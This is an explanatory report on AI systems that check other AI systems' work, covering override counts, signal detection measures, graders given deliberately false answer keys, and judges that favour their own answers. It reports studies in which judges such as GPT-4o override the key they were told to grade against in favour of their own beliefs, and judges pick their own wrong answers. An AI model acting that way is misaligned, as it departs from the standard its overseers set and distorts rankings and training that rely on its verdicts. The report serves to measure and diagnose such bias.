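# When one AI overrules another: validator asymmetry, and how to tell bias from correct correction

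## What it means for one AI to overrule another

Large language models are programs that produce text, code or answers in response to text. Developers now use them to check work as well as do it, because the models produce more than people have time to read. A model may grade an essay, choose the better of two answers, look for a mistake in a proof or comment on a change to a program. Researchers call models in these roles judges, graders, verifiers, critics, reviewers or auditors, and the names overlap. Here, a validator is any AI system that judges, checks or revises another system's output, and the proposer is the system that produced that output. An override happens when the validator's verdict or answer replaces the proposer's.

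Programmers at OpenAI work every day with an AI that reviews another AI's code. Codex, the company's coding agent, writes a change to a program and submits it as a pull request, a proposal to add code to a shared code base. A reviewer reads the change, looks through the rest of the repository, runs code where that helps, and posts comments. The reviewer is the same underlying model as the writer, with a different task. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, and that 46% of those comments lead to a change in the code, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written pull requests. The 46% and 53% figures don't measure how many comments were right, because an author can follow a bad suggestion or ignore a good one.

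On GitHub, the largest public host of such code, the writer and the reviewer can also come from different companies. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, searched public records from January 2024 to April 2026 and found 2.83 million pull requests by identifiable AI agents. Of these, 248,641 had at least one review by an AI, and in 45,269 cases, or 1.6% of the total, the reviewer was a different product from the writer. The number of these cases rose from 57 in the first quarter of 2025 to 25,492 in the third. Different products can still run on the same model, so the reviewer isn't necessarily independent of the writer. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) examines 63 published agent artifacts and finds that reviewers, critics and judges are common, but only four artifacts clearly show that the validator is independent of the system it checks.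 A validator that shares the proposer's model, context and evidence may also share its blind spots.

### Validator asymmetry

When two AI systems can overrule each other, or a third decides between them, one usually prevails more often than the other. Validator asymmetry is a pattern in which overrides between two systems run mostly in one direction. The definition deliberately includes both justified and unjustified overrides. An accountant who checks a trainee's sums will overrule the trainee far more often than the reverse, but that alone does not show prejudice against trainees.

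In this report, "validator asymmetry" concerns which AI prevails when one checks another's work, but the phrase has no settled meaning in the literature. Similar phrases concern the amount of work that goes into checking. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay on which tasks AI can learn, discusses how some problems, such as sudoku, are much easier to check than to solve. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a description of a system of cooperating agents, uses "verification asymmetry" for a design choice in which the checking agent receives one narrow claim with its evidence and does not redo the whole task.

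### What an override does to an answer

If there is a ground truth, meaning a standard of correctness independent of both systems, such as a proof check or a software test suite, an override can have three outcomes.

| Proposer's answer | Answer after the override | Name | Right answers gained or lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | correction | +1 |
| right | wrong | corruption | −1 |
| wrong | wrong | one error in place of another | 0 |

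When a task has many acceptable answers, as most programming tasks do, one AI can also replace another's right answer with a different right answer, which takes time but doesn't change accuracy.

The change in accuracy is corrections minus corruptions, so it doesn't show what share of the right answers was corrupted. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) reports both counts for 29 models that had to reconsider their own answers. No second system was involved, but corrections and corruptions are counted the same way. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, the small model Llama-3.1-8B corrected 381 of its answers and corrupted 44, and its accuracy rose by 25.5 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B also corrupted 44 answers, but it started with 1,049 right answers and lost 4.2% of them, while Llama started with only 230 and lost 19.1%.

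So the counts need denominators. The correction rate is the share of wrong answers that become right, and the corruption rate is the share of right answers that become wrong. If p is the share of answers that were right beforehand, then, as Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, sets out,

change in accuracy = (1 − p) × correction rate − p × corruption rate.

This identity holds for any set of answers scored before and after validation. It implies that checking gets harder to justify as the proposer gets better. To break even, the correction rate must be p/(1 − p) times the corruption rate. That factor is 3 when the proposer is right 75% of the time and 19 when it is right 95% of the time. In the 95% case, a validator that corrupts more than one right answer in 19 does net harm even if it corrects every error.

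Totals from before and after a review don't show how many answers the reviewer corrected and how many it corrupted, so one has to track individual answers. Reitich uses a 2024 result from Huang and colleagues, in which GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 problems and the number correct fell from 191 to 183. Since only nine answers were wrong at the start, GPT-4 may have corrected none and corrupted eight, corrected all nine and corrupted 17, or done anything in between. The published totals are consistent both with a reviewer that cannot find errors and with one that finds every error but also corrupts many correct answers.

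### Why a lopsided count proves nothing

Suppose two systems, A and B, answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. A is right on 90 and B on 60, and their errors are independent, so B is no more likely to fail on the questions A gets wrong than on the rest.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 54 | 36 |
| A wrong | 6 | 4 |

A and B disagree on 42 questions. A perfect corrector, which always sides with the right answer, overrules B 36 times and A 6 times. It overrules B six times as often as A, and every override is correct.

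A validator that never reads the answers can produce the same override counts. If it sides with A at random six times out of seven whenever A and B disagree, it overturns B 36 times and A 6 times on average, just as the perfect corrector does. The counts alone therefore can't distinguish pure favouritism from flawless judgement. But about ten of this validator's 42 overrides are corruptions, and it ends with roughly 86 right answers, compared with 96 for the perfect corrector and 90 if A's answers had simply been left to stand.

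The ratio of six assumes that A's and B's errors are independent. If B fails on every question that A fails on, A alone is right on 30 questions and B alone on none, so a perfect corrector never overturns A. If the two never fail on the same question, A alone is right on 40 and B alone on 10. A fair ratio can therefore be four to one or higher, and it can't be determined from the two accuracy scores alone.

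Reitich has a real pair that behaves much like A and B. Llama 3.2 and Mistral, two open-weight models, each solved the same 500 arithmetic problems, and then each solved them again with the other's worked solution in view. Llama was right on 419 by itself, Mistral on 173. With Llama's solutions to hand, Mistral corrected 263 answers and corrupted 10. With Mistral's solutions to hand, Llama corrected 32 and corrupted 114. Influence ran more strongly from Llama to Mistral, and in that direction it was almost all for the good. The damage came from the weaker model's smaller influence on the stronger one. Anyone who went looking for harm only in the dominant direction would have missed most of it. (Neither model had instructions to check the other, so this is influence rather than formal review, and the rates belong to this pairing and these problems.)

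Data from working systems are harder to interpret because the work under review differs. CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer, labels some of its comments as suggestions to restructure code that already works. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found that such suggestions make up 35.0% of its comments on pull requests by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 10.5% of those on pull requests by GitHub's Copilot. Each percentage is based on thousands of comments, so chance doesn't explain the gap. But the two agents may work in different repositories and languages and on changes of different sizes, and Selvanayagam and Ghaleb say the gap may come from the pull requests rather than the reviewer.

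### Sensitivity and criterion

Many validators can only accept or reject an answer. A wrong rejection becomes a corruption only if a worse answer then replaces the sound one, and the rules about who may replace what determine whether that can happen. The verdicts still need to be measured separately, usually with signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people decide whether a faint signal is present. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applied it to language models that audit other models' recommendations, treating the validator as the observer and a fault as the signal.

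A hit, in this use, is the rejection of faulty work. A false alarm is the rejection of correct work, also called a false rejection. Write H for the share of faulty work that the validator rejects and FA for the share of correct work that it rejects. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.98) is about 2.05. The two measures are

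d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

Sensitivity (d′) measures how well the validator tells faulty work from sound work. At d′ = 0, it rejects both equally often, so its verdicts carry no information. The criterion (c) measures how much evidence of a fault the validator needs before it rejects work. It is negative when the validator rejects readily and positive when it is reluctant to reject. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the standard account of how to compute both.

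Compare two validators.

| | H | FA | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral validator | 0.84 | 0.16 | 1.99 | 0.00 |
| Strict validator | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.05 | −1.03 |

The strict and neutral validators distinguish correct work from faulty work about equally well. The strict one lets through only 2% of faulty work, compared with 16% for the neutral one, but it also rejects half of all correct work. A developer who saw only the hit rates would think the strict validator was more capable, when it catches more faulty work because it rejects work more readily.

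Accuracy mixes sensitivity and criterion together. *Signal Detection Theory*, a set of notes for postgraduate students, describes two observers who are both right 80% of the time. One has H = 0.80 and FA = 0.20, the other H = 0.98 and FA = 0.38. The second is clearly better at telling the cases apart (d′ is 2.36 against 1.68), but its criterion of −0.87 cancels the advantage. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a similar coincidence in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, which tested whether language models can recognise when a request calls for an outside tool. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had nearly equal balanced accuracy (0.65 and 0.64), but gemma-2-9b hardly ever called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most requests. The obvious fix is to make gemma-2-9b readier to call the tool and Phi-3.5-mini less ready, rather than to train them further in recognising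 when it is needed.

A strict criterion doesn't prove bias either, since it can be sensible when misses do more harm than false alarms. On a batch of 1,000 items, half of them faulty, the neutral validator makes 80 misses and 80 false alarms, and the strict one makes 10 misses and 250 false alarms. The strict validator is the better choice if a miss does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as a false alarm. If only 100 of the 1,000 items are faulty, that threshold rises to about 22 times. OpenAI makes some of its validators stricter than others for this sort of reason. Trębacz and colleagues accept over-sensitive checks during training, where the aim is to catch as many mistakes as possible, but tune the reviewer that programmers use to comment only when the comment is likely to be worth reading, because people stop using a noisy tool.

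Small differences in d′ should carry little weight. The formulas assume that the evidence varies equally for faulty and sound work. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this assumption on three small models that answered factual questions, and it failed in all 42 conditions. If it also fails for validators, d′ will change as the criterion moves, which would most distort comparisons between a neutral validator and a very strict one. A single item can also change d′ substantially when hit rates are high. A validator that catches 99 out of 100 faulty items instead of 98 gains almost 0.3 in d′.

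### Three questions for every case

Judging whether an override is wrong requires ground truth. Without it, nobody can fill in the transition table or compute a hit rate. Substitutes such as the share of comments that authors act on, or the validator's own labels for its comments, are easy to collect, but both come from parties to the dispute. An answer key is better, provided someone has checked it.

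Because no validator is perfect, bias has to be judged by comparison with an equally able validator that treats both systems alike. Suppose the neutral validator from the table judges 100 answers from A, which is right 90% of the time, and 100 from B, which is right 60% of the time. It rejects about 23 of A's answers and 43 of B's, which looks like bias against B. But 63% of A's rejected answers are correct, compared with 22% of B's, which looks like bias against A. Both differences arise because A is right more often than B. A sound comparison therefore looks at how often the validator rejects correct answers from each system, and separately at how often it rejects faulty ones. A gap in either rate is a real sign of unequal treatment, though it can also arise without bias if one system's mistakes are harder to spot.

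One way to test a verdict for bias is to change only an irrelevant feature and see whether the verdict changes. The feature might be the author's name, the order of the answers or, for a judge prone to self-preference (rating its own outputs above those of others), a familiar style. Reitich tested the effect of order. Llama 3.2 wrote four candidate answers to each of 200 arithmetic problems, and another model, Qwen 2.5, picked one. Qwen chose the candidate at the top of the list 79% of the time. After Reitich shuffled the lists and changed nothing else, Qwen still chose the top candidate 67.5% of the time, but it chose the candidate that had originally been at the top only 28% of the time. Accuracy fell by just five problems, from 79.5% to 77%, so a check on accuracy alone would have found almost nothing. Shuffling needs no answer key, so it can be used where people disagree about the right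 answer. It can show that a verdict depends on an irrelevant feature, but not which of the two verdicts was correct.

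## A grader that overrules its answer key

Many automatic graders work from an answer key. The grader receives a question, a reference answer (the key) and another model's answer, and decides whether the two answers agree. In principle this takes no knowledge of the subject. But a language model used as a grader has usually learned its own answer in training, and that answer may contradict the key.

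In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) created this conflict by replacing correct answer keys with false ones. They then measured how closely 13 judges still followed the keys they were given.

### The swapped-key experiment

The questions came from four public sets: NQ-Open (questions people typed into Google), PopQA (facts about people, places and works), SciQ (science questions) and FreshQA (facts that change at different speeds). Lee and colleagues made false keys in two main ways. A random swap replaces the right answer with one of the same type from another question in the same set, such as a person for a person or a number for a number. One such swap changed the University of California's number of campuses from 10 to 126. A plausible swap uses a mistake someone might make, such as saying that Iceland is made up of "glaciers" instead of "volcanoes". GPT-5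 wrote the plausible swaps, and the researchers kept only those that none of the 13 judges took for the right answer. GPT-4o then wrote one candidate sentence to match each key, and people checked the results.

This gives four pairings for each question.

| Key | Candidate answer | Right verdict under the key |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | accept |
| true | false | reject |
| false | false, matching the key | accept |
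| false | true | reject |

Accuracy with the original key is the average over the first two rows, and accuracy with the swapped key is the average over the last two. The measure of interest is the difference:

gap = accuracy with the original key − accuracy with the swapped key

A judge that only compares the answer with the key should have a gap of zero. The largest gaps came from random swaps on SciQ. The last two columns below split the swapped-key accuracy into its two pairings.

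| Judge | Accuracy, original key | Accuracy, swapped key | Accepts false answers that match the false key | Rejects true answers that contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% | 85.5% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 14.7% | 83.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 30.3% | 42.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 47.1% | 23.1% |
| Qwen-3-4B, thinking version | 98.3% | 58.3% | 92.7% | 24.0% |
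| Qwen-3-30B, thinking version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 94.4% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 91.8% |

(The two breakdown columns don't always average exactly to the swapped-key accuracy, but the difference is under one point.)

GPT-4o's accuracy was near 50% because it rejected nearly every answer, not because it guessed. It rejected 86% of the answers that matched the false key and 85.5% of those that contradicted it, as though an answer had to both match the key and be true. No answer can do both when the key is false. In signal detection terms, if answers that contradict the key count as faulty, GPT-4o's sensitivity (d′) was about zero and its criterion (c) was −1.07. The small thinking version of Qwen made the opposite mistake and passed nearly everything, because it mostly accepted answers that either matched the key or were true.

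A judge that knew every answer and ignored the key would score 0% with swapped keys, not 50%. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B scored about 35%, part of the way from 50% to 0%. Qwen-2.5-72B accepted 77% of the true answers that the key marked as wrong.

With random swaps, GPT-4o's gap was largest on SciQ, at 48.7 points, compared with 37.3 on NQ-Open, 32.8 on FreshQA and 27.1 on PopQA. Plausible swaps produced smaller gaps, and GPT-4o's gap on SciQ fell to 22.0. Lee and colleagues suggest that judges are more likely to overrule a key when it contradicts settled scientific facts, and when it is absurd rather than believable.

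### Belief or bad instruction-following?

A judge could also fail this test because it loses track of the instructions or can't grade against any altered key. To control for this, Lee and colleagues asked each judge the questions directly, selected those where its answer differed from the original key, and made the judge's answer the new key. On NQ-Open, this left 327 questions for GPT-4o and 351 for GPT-5.

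The judges now graded about as well with the substituted key as with the original, so neither the substitution itself nor the grading format had caused the gap. The gap appeared when the new key contradicted something the judge had learned.

Belief alone does not explain the result of this control. The judge got these questions wrong, so the *original* key contradicts its answers. If belief alone decided the verdicts, accuracy should have dropped under the original key and the gap should have turned negative, but the gap stayed near zero. The judge probably held these answers weakly, since they were wrong, and deferred to whichever key it saw. If so, its verdicts depend on the strength of its beliefs as well as their content.

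Two other results fit that reading. Lee and colleagues swapped in one of the 50 people in PopQA with the most Wikipedia page views or one of the 50 with the fewest. Every judge had a much larger gap with the famous names. A judge presumably knows enough about Dwayne Johnson to tell that he did not play the Elephant Man, but may know almost nothing about an obscure name in the same slot. On FreshQA, the gaps were small for fast-changing facts and larger for facts that stay the same. This is mildly reassuring, because a judge with outdated knowledge would do the most harm by resisting a newly updated key.

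The judge's own written reasoning is the most direct evidence. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which GPT-4o graded correctly under the ordinary prompt but incorrectly when it had to reason first. In all 50, GPT-4o used outside knowledge in its reasoning to override the key. In one case, the question was who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, and both the false key and the candidate answer were Bing Russell. GPT-4o wrote that the key was incorrect, that the answer should be Shere Khan, and that the candidate was therefore wrong.

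### Prompts helped little, reasoning models a lot

The ordinary prompt told the judge to grade against a "gold target" but did not mention that the target might be false. A blunter version warned GPT-4o that the target might differ from its own knowledge and told it to use only the target. That cut the gap on SciQ with random swaps from 48.7 points to 34.1, which is still very large. Worked examples with swapped keys did not reduce the gap, which was 49.2 points.

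Reasoning before the verdict, which researchers also try as a remedy for self-preference, widened the gap here to 66.2. A majority vote over several reasoned verdicts lowered it only to 65.4. A gap of 66.2 means an accuracy of at most 33.8% with false keys, and GPT-4o could not have scored that low by rejecting every answer. It must have accepted at least about a third of the true answers that contradicted the key, compared with 14.5% under the ordinary prompt. With plausible swaps, reasoning narrowed the gap on all four sets. Lee and colleagues conclude that reasoning amplifies the judge's beliefs when the conflict is large. Their figures support this on three sets but not on PopQA, where reasoning cut the random-swap gap from 27.1 to 15.7.

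They also conclude that greater capacity doesn't help, and that the problem reflects a fundamental limitation of current judges. If capacity means the number of parameters, their results mostly agree. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the SciQ gap grew from 42.3 points at 7 billion parameters to 49.3 at 32 billion and 57.6 at 72 billion. (In the Llama-3.1 family it shrank a little, from 48.0 at 8 billion to 41.1 at 70 billion.)

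But models trained to reason at length before answering did far better in the same experiment. Qwen-3-30B lost 49.3 points, while its thinking version lost 13.8. GPT-5 lost 2.3, and at most 2.8 on any set with either kind of swap. Size also mattered among the thinking models, since the 4-billion-parameter version still lost 40.0 points. So "capacity does not help" holds only for models that answer at once, because large reasoning models mostly do follow a false key. Written-out steps can't fully explain the difference, because they made GPT-4o worse. Training is the likelier cause, though Lee and colleagues did not test that.

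### When the key really is wrong

So far, the answer key has been treated as the standard. But a judge that refuses to accept Bing Russell as Mowgli's enemy is factually correct, even though it fails at its task of grading against the key. Whether this matters in practice depends partly on how often real keys are wrong, and several audits in 2026 found errors surprisingly often.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of a popular set of 500 programming problems, each with a suite of hidden tests as its answer key. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, did not consistently solve. They found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that the problem never mentioned, and in 18.8% they checked for extra features. One suite imports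 a function called `get_annotation`, so it fails any correct fix that gives the function another name. OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't describe the whole set. But even if every other problem were sound, about 82 of the 500, or 16%, would be flawed.

OpenAI then recommended a different set, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some have the opposite fault, with tests that check too little and pass incomplete fixes. A test suite can be wrong even though it is independent of the model under test.

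Answer keys in mathematics have errors too. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags seemed valid. The following month, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original set. Here, AI disagreement with the key helped people find the errors.

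A judge that follows its answer key faithfully passes on the key's errors. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) had two judges, GPT-5 mini and a small purpose-built model called Omni-Judge, grade answers to olympiad-level mathematics problems. Two mathematicians examined 100 cases in which the judges disagreed about an answer by GPT-5. Where the problem and key were sound, Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the disagreements, usually because it failed to recognize that two expressions were equal. In the 14 cases where the problem or key was faulty, GPT-5 mini was at fault in nine and Omni-Judge in five.

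One of the 14 asks for all pairs of positive integers (m, n) such that mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key lists four pairs. GPT-5 found an infinite family that includes (9, 2), which does satisfy the condition, since 17 divides 85. GPT-5 mini, the better judge, marked GPT-5 wrong because its answer differed from the key, as its instructions required. Omni-Judge marked it right, but only because it incorrectly treated the infinite family as the same answer as the four pairs.

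Incomplete keys also cause grading errors in ordinary question answering. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, had annotators look up the facts behind 400 answers from EVOUNA, a set of AI systems' answers labeled correct or incorrect based on a key. They estimate that about 30% of the answers labeled incorrect are factually correct, while only about 4% of those labeled correct are not. The key's errors are mostly omissions of correct answers. On 26 correct answers that had been labeled incorrect, judges that saw only the key gave average scores between 0.291 and 0.339 out of 1, while judges that also received retrieved facts gave averages between 0.645 and 0.780.

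### How far should a judge trust its own answer?

These audits don't show that judges should grade by their own beliefs. Lee and colleagues' results allow a rough test of how well that would work. When the key is false, the factually correct verdict is always the opposite of the one the key requires, so a judge's factual accuracy is 100% minus its accuracy under the swapped key. On SciQ with random swaps, that is 64.9% for Qwen-2.5-72B, 63.8% for Llama-3.3-70B and 50.2% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o was factually correct when it rejected false answers, but it also rejected most of the true ones, so it was right only about half the time by either standard. GPT-5, which followed the key most faithfully, was factually correct only 4.7% of the time, as expected of a judge that follows a false key.

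These figures come from keys that are all false, on questions where the judge usually knows the answer. A judge's beliefs are less reliable on harder questions. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) tests a method in which the judge answers the question first, then uses its answer as a reference. This makes the judge much better at spotting wrong answers when its own answer is right, but it marks down correct work when it is confident in a wrong answer of its own.

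We can weigh the two risks with the break-even rule for overrides, treating the key as the proposer and the judge as the validator. In Feng and colleagues' sample, the key's rejections were right about 70% of the time, so the judge's correction rate must be at least about 2.3 times its corruption rate to break even. The key's acceptances were right about 96% of the time, so the factor rises to about 24. A judge with moderately good information can therefore help by reconsidering the key's rejections, but it would need to be extremely reliable to improve on the key's acceptances.

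Feng and colleagues built a grader, FactForm, along these lines. It normally accepts an answer that matches the key. If the answer doesn't match, FactForm consults a note of facts from Wikipedia, retrieved using only the question so that the answer can't influence the search. On fresh answers, it deducted an average of 0.082 points from correct ones, compared with 0.198 for a plain accept-or-reject judge that was given only the key. It was also somewhat more lenient, giving incorrect answers an average of 0.073 points, compared with 0.027 for the judge.

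FactForm would do badly in the swapped-key experiment, because it would pass true answers that contradict the false key whenever Wikipedia supported them. Each of those verdicts would be an error under Lee and colleagues' instructions, but a correction under instructions to grade the facts. The verdict and the evidence are the same in both cases, so they can't show by themselves whether the grader is biased. That depends on the standard it was told to apply. GPT-4o's overrides count as bias because its prompt told it to grade against the key, and it departed from the key toward its own beliefs. GPT-5 mini's rejection of the infinite family wasn't bias, although it was unfair to GPT-5.

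There are good reasons for a judge to follow the answer key strictly. The key may be newer than the judge's training data, or a researcher may have deliberately made it false to test whether a model uses the text it is given. But the judge should still flag a key that looks wrong. It can report whether the answer matches the key and, separately, whether the key seems right. A person can then review any conflicts, much as people reviewed the suspect items that AI systems flagged for OpenAI and Epoch AI.

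## A judge that prefers its own answers

Many AI judges work without an answer key. They read two models' answers to the same question and pick the better one, and sometimes the judge wrote one of them. A judge that favors its own answers too readily can distort both model rankings and training that uses its verdicts.

According to *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025), Zheng and colleagues, who introduced language models as judges in 2023, found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, but they listed "self-enhancement bias", a preference for its own answers, among its faults. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 had some ability to recognise their own writing, and that the models that were better at recognising it also favoured it more.

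Another 2024 proposal, cited in *Who Judges Matters* (2026), links self-preference to perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model. A language model generates words to which it assigns high probability, so its own text has low perplexity for it. If judges reward predictable text, they will favour their own answers even without recognising them, as well as answers from others who write the same way.

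### A strong model may deserve to win

The early studies mostly measured how often a judge chose its own answers. As with a count of overrides, you can't use that number to tell bias from correct judgment, because a strong model's answers may be better.

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) got around this with tasks whose answers a program can check: mathematics problems (MATH500), multiple-choice questions on factual knowledge (MMLU) and short programming tasks (MBPP+). They tested 11 judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven models, which ranged from a 1-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o. The judges weren't shown which model wrote each answer. They judged every pair twice, once in each order, and contradictory verdicts counted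 as a tie.

The two main measures use only questions on which exactly one of the two answers is right:

legitimate share = times the judge picks its own right answer ÷ times it picks its own answer

harmful propensity = times the judge picks its own wrong answer ÷ times its own answer is wrong

On MATH500, the legitimate share was 96.6% for Qwen2.5-72B and 95.2% for Llama-3.3-70B, so when these judges chose their own answers, they were nearly always right to. But when Qwen2.5-72B was wrong and its rival was right, it still picked its own answer 86% of the time on MATH500 and 73% on MMLU. Across the 11 judges, models that were better at a task were wrong less often, but favoured their own answers more when they were wrong. This pattern was clear on MATH500 and MMLU and weaker on MBPP+.

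A high legitimate share is weak evidence that a model judges well. A model that is right on 90 of 100 such questions and always picks its own answer, without reading either one, would have a legitimate share of 90% and a harmful propensity of 100%. Qwen2.5-72B may be close to this. If we treat its MATH500 averages as one contest, a legitimate share of 96.6% and a harmful propensity of 86% imply that it was right on at least 96% of the questions, so always choosing itself would also have given it a legitimate share of about 96%. The harmful propensity is a better guide to bias, though it has a different problem that only came to light a year later.

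### Subtracting a gold judgment

Most of the tasks that people give to AI judges have no checkable answer. For these, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used other judges as the standard. Three models from outside the contest (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3) compared each pair of answers, and their majority vote became the "gold" judgment. The DBG score, short for the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge, is

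DBG = win rate the judge gives its own answers − win rate the gold judgment gives them

The score assumes a simple model of how a judge chooses. In this model, δ is how much better the judge's answer truly is than its rival's, and b is the judge's bias toward its own answer. The judge picks its own answer with probability σ(δ + b), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. An unbiased judge would pick it with probability σ(δ), so DBG is the average of σ(δ + b) − σ(δ).

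In one contest, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3%, while its opponent, Llama-3.1-70B, gave them only 50.0%. On its own, that gap suggests self-preference. But the gold judgment gave Qwen's answers 54.5%, so Qwen's DBG score was −2.2 points, and it had rated its answers slightly too low. (The test had 500 questions, so 2.2 points is 11 of them.)

Chen, Wang and colleagues found that larger models had DBG scores closer to zero. In comparisons with Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 41.7 points and Qwen2.5-14B scored 2.1. This is compatible with the finding that stronger models favour themselves more when they are wrong, because DBG averages over all questions, not only those the model gets wrong. A strong model is wrong on few questions, so even a severe bias on those barely changes the average.

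DBG also depends on how close the contest is. A bias that raises a model's win rate from 50% to 60% in an even contest would raise it only from 95% to 96.6% in a lopsided one. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, had a DBG score of 0.6 points, but it won 92% of its comparisons, so there was little room for a higher score.

A judge can get a high DBG score without favoring its own answers, or a score of zero while making many mistakes. A judge that picks at random gives itself half the wins, so if its answers deserve to win only 8% of the comparisons, it scores 42 points despite having no preference for its own work. A judge whose answers deserve to win 60 of 100 comparisons can score zero with 40 wrong verdicts. If it picks 20 of its 40 losing answers and rejects 20 of its 60 winning ones, it still gives itself 60 wins.

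The gold judgment is itself an approximation. Chen, Wang and colleagues asked people to compare answers from two Llama models to 100 instructions. The larger model's win rate was 63% according to people and 66% according to the gold judgment, but the two agreed on only 74% of individual instructions. The gold judgment is therefore more reliable for win rates than for single verdicts.

### Another model's wrong answer

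Neither method explains why a judge prefers its own answer when that answer is worse. Harmful self-preference can only occur on questions where the judge's own answer was worse, and those questions are often hard for it. A judge that can't solve a problem may also be unable to grade solutions to it, whoever wrote them.

To separate the two, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, introduced the Evaluator Quality Baseline. They take a question on which the judge's answer lost to a reference answer, meaning that it was wrong or worse. They then find another model whose answer to the same question also lost to that reference answer. The judge compares each losing answer with the reference, and the measure is

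difference = probability that the judge votes for its own losing answer − probability that it votes for the other model's losing answer

Suppose a judge picks its own wrong answer in 50% of hard cases and a comparable model's wrong answer in 45%. The evidence of self-preference is only the difference of 5 percentage points, because the judge would have made most of those mistakes with another model's answer too. Under the older measures, harmful self-preference would be 50%.

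Roytburg and colleagues re-ran four earlier studies with this baseline, including both of the 2025 studies above and the 2024 work by Panickssery and colleagues. The re-runs covered 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 evaluation pairs. The earlier results stayed statistically significant for only 28 of 54 combinations of judge and task. On average, 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained.

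The averages hide large differences between judges. In the table, the votes for other models' answers are calculated as the votes for the judge's own answers minus the difference between the two.

| Judge and task | Votes for own losing answer | Votes for other models' losing answers | Difference (points) | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, general instructions (AlpacaEval) | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 | 1,476 |
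| Gemma-2-9B, general instructions (AlpacaEval) | 43.5% | 20.6% | 22.9 | 324 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 35.5% | 35.2% | 0.3 | 145 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 | 58 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH500 | 21.4% | 25.2% | −3.8 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH500 | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 | 20 |
| GPT-4, news summaries (XSum) | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 | 104 |

Qwen2.5-0.5B, which had the very large DBG score, is guessing, since it votes for losing answers half the time whether or not it wrote them. Qwen2.5-72B does favour its own wrong solutions in mathematics, although the estimate comes from only 20 examples.

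The average of 10.4% is low partly because it includes judges that leaned against their own answers. On MATH500, seven of the 11 judges had negative differences, which offset the 20 points for Qwen2.5-72B. The average reduction of 98.8% on that benchmark therefore doesn't mean that self-preference had vanished.

The count of surviving results can also mislead, because statistical significance depends on the number of examples as well as the size of the effect. Qwen2.5-7B favoured itself by 9.4 points on MATH500, but with 29 examples the result narrowly missed significance. Llama-3.1-8B favoured itself by 1.0 point on the programming tasks, and with 107 examples the result was significant. So although half the findings survive, some of those biases may be too small to matter, and some of the judges without a significant result may still be biased.

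The results on news summaries are the hardest to reconcile with the early study, because it had made self-recognition a leading explanation. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both voted for other models' losing summaries more often than for their own losing ones, by 18 to 23 points. But the method matches answers only on whether they lost, not on how badly. GPT-4's substitutes came from the newer models Llama-3.1-405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes-3-405B, whose losing summaries may have been better than GPT-4's. The re-run removes the evidence of self-preference on news summaries, but it doesn't prove that GPT-4 is biased against itself.

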